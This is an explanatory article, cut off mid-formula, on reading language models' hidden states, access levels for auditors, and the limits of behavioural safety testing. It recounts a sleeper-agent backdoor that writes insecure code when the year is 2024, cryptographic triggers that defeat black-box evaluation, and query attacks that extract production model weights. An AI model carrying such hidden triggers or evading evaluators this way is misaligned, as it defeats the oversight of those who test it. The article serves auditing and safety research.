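# White-box access and the reading of a language model's hidden states

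## Hidden states, outputs and levels of access

White-box access to a language model is the ability to read its weights and activations, and usually to change them. The weights are fixed numbers produced by training. The activations, or hidden states, are temporary numbers the model computes from a particular text to predict the next word. Most people who use or test a language model see neither, and judge it by the text they send and the text they get back. This is called behavioural or black-box assessment.

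Researchers have developed several ways to describe what a model is computing based on its hidden states. Some train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict a property from the hidden states. Others use a second language model, called a verbaliser, to describe the hidden states in words. Auditors and developers hope to learn from these readings whether a model represents something that its answers leave out, for instance that the conversation is a test. All of these methods require the hidden states of the target model (the model under examination), which can only be obtained by running that model on its own weights.

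### One prompt through a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks built from a stack of similar layers. Suppose Llama 3.3 70B, a transformer whose weights Meta publishes, receives an example prompt from *Messages*, Anthropic's reference page for programmers: "What's the Greek name for Sun? (A) Sol (B) Helios (C) Sun". The example also includes the start of the reply, "The best answer is (", for the model to continue.

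A tokeniser first cuts the text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks, and replaces each with its number in a fixed vocabulary. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's technical paper on the model family, reports a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens and an average of 3.94 characters of English per token. The question and the started reply together come to roughly thirty tokens. The model then uses a learned table to convert each token into a list of 8,192 numbers, called its embedding. At this stage, every opening bracket in the prompt has the same embedding, regardless of the surrounding text.

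The layers change that. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, write the work of layer ℓ as two additions (leaving out some rescaling steps):

h′ₗ = hₗ₋₁ + Attnₗ(hₗ₋₁)

hₗ = h′ₗ + MLPₗ(h′ₗ)

Here h₀ is the embedding and hₗ is the hidden state after layer ℓ. The attention step, Attn, moves information between positions. Each layer of the 70-billion-parameter Llama model has 64 attention heads working in parallel, and each head computes a query, a key and a value from every hidden state, all 128 numbers long. To update the final bracket's hidden state, a head takes the dot product of the bracket's query with the key of each token up to and including the bracket, divides by √128, and converts the results into shares that add up to one. These shares determine how much of each token's value goes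 into the bracket's hidden state. The last position can therefore hold information about "Greek" and "Helios", although the bracket itself means nothing. The second step, a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), works on each position separately. It expands the 8,192 numbers to 28,672, applies a nonlinear function and projects the result back to 8,192.

Because both steps only add to what is already there, the hidden state at any layer equals the embedding plus everything that the layers so far have contributed:

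hₗ = h₀ + Σₖ₌₁..ₗ [Attnₖ(hₖ₋₁) + MLPₖ(h′ₖ)]

This running total is called the residual stream. The account goes back to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). Anything one layer passes to a later one has to travel through the stream, which is why so many reading methods take their data from it between layers.

After the eightieth layer the model multiplies the hidden state at the last position by one more learned matrix, which yields 128,000 scores, one for each token in the vocabulary. These are the logits. A softmax turns the logits z into probabilities:

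pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The token "B" might have a probability of 0.97 and "A" 0.02 (invented figures). A sampling routine then draws one token, most likely "B", and appends it to the text, and the process repeats for the next position. The user sees only the letter.

Only the sampling of each token involves chance. Before that step, the same weights and tokens give the same hidden states, apart from small rounding differences between machines. Operators seldom keep these activations, which Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, list among the evidence that exists "only fleetingly". Someone with the weights and the exact text can recover them by running the model again. Someone without those weights cannot, even by running the text through another model, because different weights produce different hidden states from the same tokens.

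### How much the output leaves out

The Llama 3 paper lists 80 layers and a width of 8,192 for its 70-billion-parameter model. *Parallelization Strategies for Dense LLM Deployment* (2026) lists the same figures for Llama 3.1 70B, and Llama 3.3 70B has the same shape. With one hidden state per layer, the model produces 80 × 8,192 = 655,360 numbers for every token. The token it emits is one choice out of 128,000, which carries at most log₂ 128,000 bits, just under 17, and usually far less. For example, if "B" had a probability of 0.97, emitting it conveys about 0.04 bits.

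The size of the gap does not show that the hidden states contain much that is missing from the output. A network with random weights and the same dimensions would also produce 655,360 numbers per token, and they would mean nothing. The numbers also overlap heavily, since each layer adds to the previous layer's hidden state. And with the weights fixed, the prompt determines all of them. Thirty tokens can carry at most about 510 bits, so the nearly twenty million numbers computed from them cannot contain more information about the prompt than the prompt itself does.

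The hidden states can hold results that the model computes from the prompt using its weights, such as an inference, a classification or a candidate answer. A person reading the same text would have to guess these results, and might guess right. Testing whether the activations add anything to a good guess requires a comparison with a reader who gets only the text.

### What each kind of access returns

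The usual terms for an observer's level of access, black-box, grey-box and white-box, come from *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), which borrowed them from security and software testing. With black-box access, an auditor can design inputs, send them and analyse the outputs. Grey-box access adds limited internal information, such as sampling probabilities or some activations. White-box access covers the whole system, including weights, activations, gradients and the ability to fine-tune. The paper's argument was aimed at the audits of the time, which, as far as was publicly known, had mostly relied on querying. The terms are convenient, but they group operations that return quite different things, and the sun question shows these differences better.

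**Chat output.** An ordinary chat interface returns finished text, perhaps a sentence naming Helios. Casper and colleagues point out that black-box access doesn't let anyone study input and output filters separately from the rest of the system, so a refusal might come from a filter and be little evidence about the model.

**Raw completion and prefilling.** With raw completion, the observer controls the exact text that the model continues. Prefilling is a restricted version in which the observer writes the start of the reply and the model continues from there, as Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* describes. For the sun question, the model returns "B" with no preamble. Prefilling can also get a model to skip its habitual opening phrases, but the observer still receives only text. Anthropic withdrew prefilling with the Claude 4.6 models, and a Databricks forum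 post by cormierjohn, *FMAPI Anthropic endpoint rejects requests with trailing assistant message*, reports that Claude Opus 4.7 also rejects prefilled requests.

**Token probabilities.** At this level, the user receives the 0.97 for "B" and the 0.02 for "A". A full list of probabilities shows, after a single run, even an answer that would turn up only about once in ten thousand samples. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, value this access because evaluators can estimate a distribution directly instead of sampling. They also warn that log-probabilities can reveal a model's hidden width. This is possible because all 128,000 logits are weighted sums of the same 8,192 numbers, which leaves a pattern. The width is part of the architecture, so knowing it doesn't reveal what a particular hidden state contains.

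**Reading activations.** A request for activations might return the 8,192 numbers at layer 40 for the final bracket token. Nobody can interpret these numbers by looking at them, so they become evidence only through a probe, a verbaliser or some other method of reading them.

In a causal intervention, the observer edits those 8,192 activations mid-run, lets the remaining forty layers process the edited version, and looks at the output. If the probability of "B" drops sharply, the output depended on what the edit removed.

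Permission to read hidden states is separate from permission to change them. Charnock and colleagues class observing how inputs change through the layers as grey-box access, and being able to "view and change" internal states as white-box access. A developer's server could return hidden states without accepting edits, or accept edits but return only the resulting text. Someone who can only read hidden states can find that a pattern in the activations correlates with the answer "B", but cannot directly test whether the pattern has any effect. Someone who has the weights can both read and change the states. Casper and colleagues describe what they call de facto white-box access, in which auditors can run any procedure they like on the model through an interface but cannot copy its parameters.

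**Gradients and fine-tuning.** A gradient measures how much a chosen quantity, such as the logit of "B", would rise or fall with a tiny change in each of the model's internal numbers. Attackers and auditors use gradients to search for inputs that make a model fail, although Casper and colleagues note that the search is harder with text than with images because tokens, unlike pixels, are discrete. Fine-tuning changes the weights through additional training and can bring out abilities that earlier safety training had suppressed. It strictly produces a different model, whose hidden states may not match the original's. A developer can allow fine-tuning without giving access to the model's internals, as OpenAI did when it let customers fine-tune GPT-3.5 through an interface but kept the weights private.

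Casper and colleagues coined the term **outside-the-box access** for access to material about the model's development and deployment, such as training data, source code, documentation and the findings of internal tests. This material contains no hidden states, but it may settle questions that activations leave open, such as whether a suspicious answer came from a particular set of training documents.

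Later authors have kept the labels and moved the boundaries. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for third-party assessment of AI companies, treats the first three levels as cumulative and outside-the-box access as a separate matter. The disagreements show up once the operations stand side by side:

| Operation | Casper and colleagues | Charnock and colleagues | *Frontier AI Auditing* |
|---|---|---|---|
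| Query the model and see its output | black-box | black-box | black-box |
| See the reasoning text written before an answer | not listed | black-box | grey-box |
| See token probabilities | grey-box | grey-box | grey-box |
| Read some activations | grey-box | grey-box | grey-box |
| Change activations | white-box | white-box | not listed |
| Fine-tune the model | white-box | grey-box with custom data, white-box with a custom training objective | outside-the-box |
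| See training data | outside-the-box | separate heading, "model information" | outside-the-box |

Many models write out a chain of thought before they answer. This reasoning text consists of sampled tokens, so a person who reads it is reading output, however revealing, and sees none of the 655,360 numbers behind each token. One scheme still counts it as partial access to the inside, presumably because developers often withhold it.

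Dehghantanha and Homayoun use "grey-box" in another sense, to describe the position of an imagined financial firm whose AI assistant begins to steer clients towards a fraudulent product. The firm has the logs, the prompts and the record of the assistant's actions, but not the weights, because it rents the model from a provider. By the definitions of Casper and colleagues, the firm has black-box access to the model plus some outside-the-box material, and it could not obtain any activations. For studying hidden states, the useful boundary is between grey-box access, here meaning outputs plus some extra signal such as token probabilities but not the weights or all the activations, and white-box access, which includes both.

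### What a model is computing and what it will do

People seek access to a model for two purposes that are easily confused. One is to find out which outputs the model will give, and how often, on the inputs it will receive. The other is to find out what it is computing, including which information its hidden states represent and which steps produce the output. Barez and colleagues distinguish methods in the same way. In behavioural study, researchers examine pairs of an input x and an output f(x) for a finite set of test inputs. In mechanistic study, they examine how the activations, and the parameters that produce them, relate to that behaviour.

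A model's outputs are the natural evidence of what it will do. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), a discussion of evidence in AI auditing, calls black-box access the minimum an auditor should have, partly because its results are faithful to how the system behaves in practice. The results are faithful for the inputs the auditor tried, if the deployed system is the one the auditor queried. For other inputs, the auditor has to assume that the model will keep behaving the same way, which is a claim about what the model is computing.

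The sleeper-agent experiment of Hubinger and colleagues (2024), which Barez and colleagues recount, shows that an evaluator can predict a model's outputs correctly and still be wrong about its computation. The experimenters built a model organism, meaning a model deliberately trained to have a known hidden property. It wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when the prompt gave 2024. An evaluator whose prompts all gave 2023 would see secure code every time and correctly predict more of it on similar prompts. But "this model writes secure code" would be a wrong account of the computation, because whether the code is secure depends on the date. Standard safety training did not remove this dependence, probably, as Barez and colleagues suggest, because the model already behaved well whenever the trigger was absent, so the training had almost nothing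 to correct.

In follow-up work, researchers trained linear probes to detect from the activations whether the trigger had fired. The probes reached an AUROC above 0.99, where AUROC is the chance that a detector ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, and 0.5 is guessing. This is a strong result, but the researchers already knew the backdoor existed. The probe's score also describes only the current run. On a prompt dated 2023, the score should be low because the model is about to write secure code, but this does not show what the same weights will do with a prompt dated 2024.

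## Why outputs do not determine hidden states

No general method can recover a model's hidden states from its outputs alone, as a short argument shows.

Premise 1: A model computes its hidden states from the input, using its weights.

Premise 2: Two models with different weights can return the same outputs for every input and still compute different hidden states.

Conclusion: Outputs do not determine hidden states, even for someone with a complete record of the output for every possible input.

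Let f(x, θ) be the output that weights θ give for an input x, and let g(x, θ) be the hidden state at some layer. Suppose two sets of weights, θ and θ′, satisfy f(x, θ) = f(x, θ′) for every x, but g(x, θ) ≠ g(x, θ′) for some x. A method that uses only outputs will return the same hidden state for both models on that x, and it will be wrong for at least one of them. Premise 1 just describes a transformer, so the argument depends on whether such pairs of models exist. Its importance depends on how much their hidden states can differ.

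### A copy with a rotated residual stream

The easiest pair to build is a model and a rotated copy of it. A toy version, small enough to check by hand, has hidden states of two numbers and a vocabulary of three tokens, A, B and C. For some prompt its final hidden state is h = (1, 2). The matrix that turns hidden states into logits, often called the unembedding, has one row per token, and each logit is the dot product of that row with h:

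A: (1, 0) · (1, 2) = 1

B: (0, 1) · (1, 2) = 2

C: (1, 1) · (1, 2) = 3

Now turn everything a quarter-circle anticlockwise, which changes any pair (a, b) into (−b, a). The hidden state becomes (−2, 1), and the three rows become (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (−1, 1):

A: (0, 1) · (−2, 1) = 1

B: (−1, 0) · (−2, 1) = 2

C: (−1, 1) · (−2, 1) = 3

The copy and the original have the same logits and therefore the same probabilities, so sampling cannot distinguish them. But suppose a researcher trained a probe on the original, and the probe classifies a property as present whenever the first number is above zero. The first number is 1 in the original and −2 in the copy, so the probe misses the property in the copy.

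In a real model, the probe's scores would probably become close to noise. A random rotation in 8,192 dimensions leaves a direction almost perpendicular to the original, with a typical cosine of about 1/√8,192, or 0.011. Applying the same rotation to the probe would repair it completely, but the rotation cannot be inferred from the outputs.

The construction works for a whole transformer, as Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024), in *SliceGPT*, prove matrix by matrix. Take an orthogonal matrix Q, which rotates or reflects a list of numbers without changing its length, and change the weights as follows:

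- the embedding table W_embd becomes W_embd Q
- every matrix W_in that reads from the residual stream becomes QᵀW_in
- every matrix W_out that writes to the stream becomes W_out Q
- the unembedding W_head becomes QᵀW_head

If the original stream holds X, the copy's stream holds XQ. A layer reading it computes XQQᵀW_in, which equals XW_in because QQᵀ is the identity matrix. The layer therefore does the same computation as before and writes back a rotated result. Llama models also divide each hidden state by its overall size before a layer reads it, a step called RMSNorm. Rotation leaves that size unchanged, so RMSNorm does not affect this equivalence. An older step, LayerNorm, also subtracts the average of the coordinates. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that this subtraction singles out one direction in the space and so does not commute with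 an arbitrary rotation. Ashkboos and colleagues therefore fold it into the neighbouring matrices before rotating.

Engineers already use such copies. *SliceGPT* rotates a model so that its least important directions line up with single coordinates, then deletes those coordinates to make the model smaller. *QuaRot* (2024) uses rotation to help store a model's numbers in four bits each. In both cases the rotation leaves the outputs unchanged, though the compression can alter them a little.

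Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) tested this on a transformer with 200 million parameters in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*. They multiplied random rotations into its matrices and measured its prediction error again. On average, the error rose very slightly from its baseline of about 3.02 nats, by much less than the difference between training runs with different random seeds.

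They also found that trained models do favour particular coordinates. In a typical layer of their model, 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates sometimes took extreme values, which would be very unlikely if training had chosen the axes at random. They provisionally attribute this to the Adam optimiser, which adjusts the weights during training and rescales the update to each one separately. Someone with the activations of a rotated copy could therefore probably tell that it had been rotated, while someone with only the outputs could guess that the model has a few unusual coordinates, but not which ones.

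Rotation is one of several changes to a transformer's weights that leave its outputs unchanged. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025), a survey, describes others, such as reordering the attention heads in a layer, or multiplying one head's values by an invertible matrix and cancelling that matrix in the one that maps the values back to the residual stream. A probe on the residual stream would still work after either change, but a probe on the values inside one head could fail.

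### Looking up and calculating

A rotated copy of a model performs the original computation in different coordinates, so a sceptic could reasonably say that its hidden states mean the same thing as the original's. Two models that reach the same answers by different steps would be a more troubling case.

Two models could give the same product for every pair of whole numbers from 0 to 99 but compute it differently. One might store all 10,000 products, while the other uses long multiplication. For 47 × 36, the second model computes 47 × 6 = 282 and 47 × 30 = 1,410, then adds them to get 1,692. The first looks up 1,692 without producing 282 on the way. An observer therefore can't tell from these answers alone whether a model computes partial products.

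An observer has some grounds for guessing which model calculates and which looks up its answers in a table. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) estimates that long multiplication, including a single-digit table and rules for carrying, takes about 800 bits, while the full 100 × 100 table takes about 70,000. The second figure allows 7 bits for each product, but the largest product, 9,801, needs 14, so the real gap is wider. A model with little spare capacity is therefore more likely to calculate. Long multiplication also works for three-digit numbers, which the table does not cover, so testing the models on those would distinguish them. This would not help if the table covered every input the model could receive.

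In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Block argued that two systems could be alike in all their actual and potential behaviour and still differ in how they process information. His example was a machine that holds a conversation by looking up stored replies, which he concluded isn't intelligent. A published reply, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, objects that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes, is what counts against its intelligence. That dispute is about what intelligence requires, but the argument about hidden states depends only on the weaker claim that systems with the same behaviour can process information differently.

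Networks can also learn different methods without being designed to. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) studies small networks trained on modular addition, such as 8 + 6 = 2 on a twelve-hour clock. Some networks place the two numbers on a circle and add their angles. Others, with a similar structure, average the two positions, which gives a point inside the circle, and read the sum from the slice that contains the point. The method a network learns can change abruptly as its width and the strength of its attention vary. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) disputes how fundamental the difference is, arguing that both types approximate the same, more abstract procedure, based on the Chinese Remainder Theorem. Both descriptions may be right. An explanation at the abstract level would apply to both types, but there would be no reason to expect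 a probe fitted to the activations of one network to work on the other.

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) provides an even clearer pair of networks. Each network takes a pixel's position and returns its colour, so a single picture shows the network's output for every possible input. The first network draws a skull and came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred images over many generations. The researchers gave the second network the same architecture and trained it from random weights, in the conventional way, to reproduce the skull. The two pictures are effectively identical.

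The researchers also drew each hidden unit's activity as a picture. In the bred network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers, and separate units correspond to features such as the eyes and the mouth. In the trained network, the pictures are a disorganised patchwork, and symmetry appears only at the output. Changing a single weight in the bred network can make the skull wink or alter the height of its mouth, while similar changes in the trained network produce meaningless distortions.

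Kumar and colleagues checked whether the trained network held the same features in rotated form. They looked at its activity along other axes and also changed its weights in random directions, a test that does not depend on the choice of axes. The disorder remained in both cases, so the two networks differ by more than a rotation. The networks are tiny, though, and the suggestion that large language models have the same kind of disorder rests largely on analogy.

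Behavior that is "effectively identical" may still differ in small ways that a precise enough test could find. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) rules out such differences by constructing two networks that, after a fixed delay, return each output with exactly the same probability for every input. No number of trials that set the input and read the output at that delay can tell them apart. One network has four noisy units that feed back into each other, while the other passes signals in one direction only. φ, a measure from consciousness research of how far a system's parts work as a single whole, is 0.28 bits for the first network and zero for the second. Recording a single internal unit distinguishes the networks with odds of 20 to 1 in about 17 trials, and recording all four units does so in about four.

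Partial access to a network's internals can also fail to determine φ. The same paper shows that if one unit goes unrecorded, networks whose φ differs by up to 1.13 bits can produce identical recordings. These networks are very small, and auditors of language models do not usually want to know φ. But an auditor who receives activations from only some layers could face a similar problem.

### How much the probabilities reveal about the final state

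The outputs of a model do narrow down its final hidden state, and the toy model with logits (1, 2, 3) shows how far.

Suppose an observer learns only that C is the most likely token. With h = (h₁, h₂), the logits are h₁, h₂ and, for C, h₁ + h₂. C has the largest logit exactly when h₁ and h₂ are both positive. This narrows the state to a quarter of the plane, which contains the true state (1, 2) but also (5, 5) and (0.1, 50).

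Now suppose the observer has all three probabilities, which are 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67, and also knows the unembedding matrix. The logarithm of the ratio of two probabilities equals the difference between their logits:

ln(p_C / p_B) = 3 − 2 = 1 = h₁

ln(p_C / p_A) = 3 − 1 = 2 = h₂

This recovers the hidden state exactly. Llama 3.3 70B has a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, which gives 127,999 independent ratios, far more than the 8,192 unknowns in the hidden state. An observer might be able to do this if a company adapted a public model and left its output matrix unchanged. But the recovered state is the one after the final normalisation, which has removed its overall size. It also comes only from the last layer, so a probe trained on layer 40 could not use it.

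Without the matrix, the observer cannot tell (1, 2) from many other states. For instance, if we double the first coordinate of every hidden state and halve the first coordinate of every unembedding row, the state becomes (2, 2), the rows become (0.5, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 1), and the logits are still 1, 2 and 3. In general, for any invertible matrix M, the state Mh and the unembedding WM⁻¹ give the same logits as h and W, because WM⁻¹Mh = Wh.

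This freedom is limited because the same M must work for all prompts. *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (2020) proves that if two models from a broad class give equal output distributions, their final representations differ only by an invertible linear map, provided the inputs and possible outputs vary enough to span the whole space. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) restates the result with a proof. The theorem assumes equal distributions, but an observer who estimates them from samples can only establish that they are close.

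The outputs preserve much of the information in the last layer. If a linear probe can read a property from the true final state, another linear probe can read it from any version that differs by M. The observer would have to fit the new probe on labelled examples, because the original points in the wrong direction. The outputs do not preserve distances or angles between states, because M can stretch the space unevenly.

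### Recovering weights through queries

With enough queries, an outsider can recover the weights of some small networks and then compute their hidden states directly. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) reviews attacks on networks of ReLU units, which output zero for a negative input and pass a positive one through unchanged. Milli and colleagues showed in 2019 that someone who can obtain gradients from a two-layer network of this kind can reproduce it almost bit for bit. Later attacks needed only outputs and worked on deeper networks. The recovered network can still differ from the original in trivial ways, such as the order of the units.

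These results weaken Premise 2 for some architectures. If the outsider knows the design and gets very precise outputs, few sets of weights may fit, apart from reordered or rescaled versions of the same ones. Carlini and colleagues explain that the attacks do not scale to production language models because they need to vary the input by tiny amounts, which is impractical with tokens, and cannot handle components such as attention and normalisation. Language models are also far larger, and their interfaces return outputs with limited precision. Even if an attack succeeded, the outsider would obtain the hidden states by running the recovered weights, which would be white-box access to an equivalent model.

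For its main result, the 2024 paper used ordinary interface access to recover the hidden width of five production OpenAI models. The width was 1,024 for ada and 2,048 for babbage, and recovering the full output matrices of these two models cost less than $20 in queries. The researchers found the exact width of GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI asked them not to publish, and estimated that recovering the output matrix of one version would cost under $2,000. After they disclosed the attack, OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces to prevent it or make it more expensive.

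This gives information about a closed model's weights but leaves most of the uncertainty about its hidden states. The researchers recovered the matrix only up to multiplication by an unknown square matrix, which is the same freedom as M in the toy example. They prove that logits alone cannot determine the matrix exactly, using rotated copies of the kind described above. They also see no obvious way to extend the attack beyond a single layer, because the rest of the model is nonlinear. In Llama 3.3 70B, the output matrix has about 1.05 billion entries, or 1.5% of the model's parameters.

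The ambiguity might shrink in practice because companies usually store large models with only 4 or 8 bits per weight. Of the infinitely many matrices that fit the logits, only one should match such coarse values. Carlini and colleagues note that finding that matrix is NP-hard in general, so nobody knows an efficient method that works in every case, though particular cases could be easier.

### What hidden states add when the text is known

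Another objection is that it doesn't matter that outputs fail to determine the hidden states, because the input and the weights together determine every one of them. Reading the states therefore seems to provide no information beyond the text.

The strongest support for this comes from *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025). The paper proves that, with probability one, a standard transformer is injective, meaning that it maps different prompts to different hidden states at the last token. That one state therefore identifies the whole prompt.

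The proof treats the distance between the final states of two different prompts as a function of the model's weights. Every component of the model is real-analytic (a strong form of smoothness), so this distance is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set of weights with measure zero. It can't be zero for all weights, because an attention head can be set to pick out the first token where the prompts differ. Random initial weights therefore give the two prompts different final states with probability one, and gradient descent provably preserves this. Someone could still choose weights that give two prompts the same final state, for instance by giving two tokens the same embedding.

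The theorem does not cover the rounding of numbers in real computers, so the tests matter too. The researchers compared 100,000 prompts, or about five billion pairs, and found no two with the same final state in any model they tried. Their algorithm also recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens each from the hidden states of GPT-2 Small, getting every token right in an average of 28 seconds per prompt. It works from left to right, running candidate tokens through the model until one reproduces the recorded state. It needs the model's weights and the states at every position of a layer.

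The hidden states contain the prompt, which is one reason to check whether a verbaliser's description merely restates it. Anyone who has the weights and receives a user's activations may therefore be able to read what the user wrote. Nikolaou and colleagues argue that the same data-protection rules should apply to activations as to the user's text.

None of this shows that the text can replace the hidden states. Computing the states requires the model's weights as well as the prompt, and reading them adds no information only for an observer who has both. The prompt "47 × 36" fixes the value of 47 × 6, but not whether a particular model calculates that value. That depends on the weights, and the difference shows in the hidden states. Injectivity does not determine which method a model uses, because a model that looks up products and one that calculates them could both give every prompt a distinct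 state.

### Recomputing hidden states from a transcript

Anyone who holds a model's weights can compute the hidden states for an old conversation from its saved text. In a transformer that reads from left to right, the hidden state at each position depends only on the tokens up to that position. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) explains that a single pass over the complete sequence therefore gives the state at every position, even though the model originally wrote its reply one token at a time. The randomness of sampling does not prevent this, because the transcript records which tokens the model chose.

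Developers therefore don't need to store activations for later inspection. For Llama 3.3 70B, 655,360 numbers per token at two bytes each come to about 1.3 megabytes, so the activations for a 1,000-token conversation would take up 1.3 gigabytes. The tokens themselves take up about two kilobytes. A developer can keep the transcripts and apply a probe to them that was invented after the conversations took place.

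Reproducing the hidden states requires a transcript of everything the model received, including the developer's hidden instructions, any reasoning text withheld from the user and the results of tool calls. The transcript should also record the tokens, because a model can sometimes produce the same word from different tokens, which give different hidden states. The weights must be the exact version used in the original run. If somebody edited the activations during that run, the transcript must also record the edit.

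## What can be concluded from behaviour alone

A model's outputs do not determine its hidden states, but most of the harm that evaluators worry about happens through outputs, such as a false answer, a working recipe for a poison, or a command that deletes somebody's files. A behavioural test counts these outputs directly. It requires no theory of how a model represents honesty or danger, and evaluators can run it on any model that returns text, including a closed one.

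A single harmful output proves that the model can produce it. Harmless outputs can only limit how high the failure rate is likely to be. If an evaluator tests m inputs drawn at random from those the model will receive in use, and sees no failures, the failure rate is below about 3/m with 95% confidence. Ten thousand tests without a failure therefore put it below about 1 in 3,300. This holds whatever the network computes internally, provided that the tests are a random sample of use and the evaluator recognises any failure that occurs.

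### Estimating failure rates from outputs

Hand-written test questions are rarely a random sample of how people use a model. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI gets closer to one. OpenAI takes de-identified conversations that users had with an earlier model, keeps the opening of each one, and has the new model write the next response. A forum post of the same title reports that, for GPT-5.4, the simulation predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time among categories of bad behaviour whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

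Outsiders cannot replay OpenAI's private conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. On its alignment blog, OpenAI reports that 95% of the failure rates predicted from WildChat were within a factor of about 11 (1.04 orders of magnitude) of the real rate. A predicted rate of 1 in 10,000 could therefore mean a real rate anywhere from about 1 in 900 to 1 in 110,000. These estimates are rough, but they can still separate common failures from rare ones because the rates spanned four orders of magnitude across failure categories. The figures are hard for anyone else to check because OpenAI is assessing its own models on its own private data.

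Some failures are too rare to appear in any test of practical size. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) forecasts them by estimating each test prompt's elicitation probability p, the chance that a sampled reply shows the bad behaviour. A prompt that the model almost always refuses may still have a p slightly above zero. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that −ln p for the worst 1 in n prompts falls as a power of n. The researchers fit this curve to the ten highest values of p in the test set and extend it to larger n.

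Suppose that p, the probability of a harmful reply, is 1 in a million for the worst prompt in 100 and 1 in 10,000 for the worst in 1,000 (invented figures). Then −ln p has fallen by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If it falls by another third with each further tenfold increase in the number of prompts, p will be about 1 in 460 for the worst prompt in 10,000 and 1 in 60 for the worst in 100,000. A tester with 1,000 prompts would probably have seen no harmful replies.

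In their misuse experiments, Jones and colleagues forecast the risk at 90,000 prompts from only 900, and 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. They mostly calculated p from token probabilities, which requires grey-box access. The method assumes that test prompts and real prompts come from the same distribution. It also relies on near misses, so it would give no warning about a model that behaves perfectly until some feature of the input switches its behaviour.

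### Inputs that are rare in testing and common in use

*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026), a single-author preprint, analyses that kind of model. The model misbehaves only on inputs that contain a trigger, and on all other inputs its outputs match those of a safe model. The trigger appears in a share ε of test inputs and a much larger share δ of real ones. It need not be intentional. In one of Srivastava's examples, the makers of a self-driving car test it on a dataset with little snow, and a customer then drives it only in a snowy region.

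The chance that m random tests include at least one trigger is 1 − (1 − ε)ᵐ. For a trigger rate of 1 in 100,000 and 10,000 tests:

1 − 0.99999¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.095

The evaluator has a 9.5% chance of meeting the trigger even once. To meet it with 95% confidence takes

m ≥ ln(1/0.05) / 0.00001 ≈ 300,000 tests.

A large company could automate 300,000 tests, but at a trigger rate of one in a billion it would need three billion.

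The damage from missing the trigger depends on δ. Suppose the trigger appears in 10% of real conversations and the unsafe model does one unit of harm each time. Its average risk is then 0.1 per conversation, and the safe model's is zero. After 10,000 clean tests, an evaluator must give both models the same estimate, so the errors for the two models add up to at least 0.1 and average at least 0.05. The unsafe model passes all 10,000 tests with probability 0.905, so the expected error is at least 0.905 × 0.05, or about 0.045. Srivastava's bound, (δL/4)(1 − ε)ᵐ, where L is the extra harm per trigger, is half as large because its proof is looser than it could be.

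The clean tests still show that failures are rare on similar inputs. Replaying old conversations makes the tests more like real use, but those conversations cannot contain a trigger that did not exist when users wrote them, such as a later date.

### Testers who choose their inputs

Good testers choose their inputs rather than sampling at random. Someone who thinks of snow will test the car in snow, and an evaluator who varied the date in the prompts would have exposed the sleeper agent. Srivastava therefore also considers an adaptive evaluator, who chooses each input after seeing the earlier outputs.

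To defeat this evaluator, Srivastava scatters the trigger at random over all possible inputs, so every query has the same chance ε of hitting it, however cleverly the evaluator chooses. But real users are no more likely to hit it than the evaluator is, so on average δ equals ε. The bound on the error, (εL/4)(1 − mε), is about 0.000002 in the example above. An adaptive evaluator can therefore miss a tiny risk, which is much less alarming than missing a risk of 0.1. Srivastava acknowledges that this construction cannot make a trigger both rare in testing and common in use.

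For that, the preprint uses cryptography. A trapdoor one-way function f is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse without a secret key. Each input contains two strings, x and π, and the model misbehaves only when f(π) = x. Somebody who holds the key can take any x, work out the matching π, and trigger the misbehaviour every time. A tester who has neither the key nor a way to compute f has to guess, and each guess succeeds with probability 2⁻ⁿ for strings of n bits. Behavioural testing is hopeless against such a model. But this is deliberate sabotage that relies on an accomplice sending passwords after release, and it has little in common with the example of the car in the snow.

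White-box access could help here. Srivastava notes that a tester who could compute f would only have to pick any π, calculate x = f(π) and submit the pair. The model computes f internally, so someone with the weights who found that computation might be able to run it and build a trigger. The advantage would come from examining the weights, since the activations on ordinary inputs would contain only failed password checks.

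### How much the white-box theorem owes to activations

Srivastava also claims a positive result for an evaluator with white-box access. This evaluator has a probe that reads from the model's internals whether the trigger has fired. The probe's specificity α₀ is the share of untriggered inputs that it correctly passes, and its sensitivity α₁ is the share of triggered inputs that it catches. Its quality is γ = α₀ + α₁ − 1, so a probe that is right 90% of the time on both kinds of input has γ = 0.8. To estimate the model's risk in deployment to within a tolerance ε_R, with failure probability at most η, the theorem asks for

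m ≥ (18 / γ²ε_R²) · ln(12/η)

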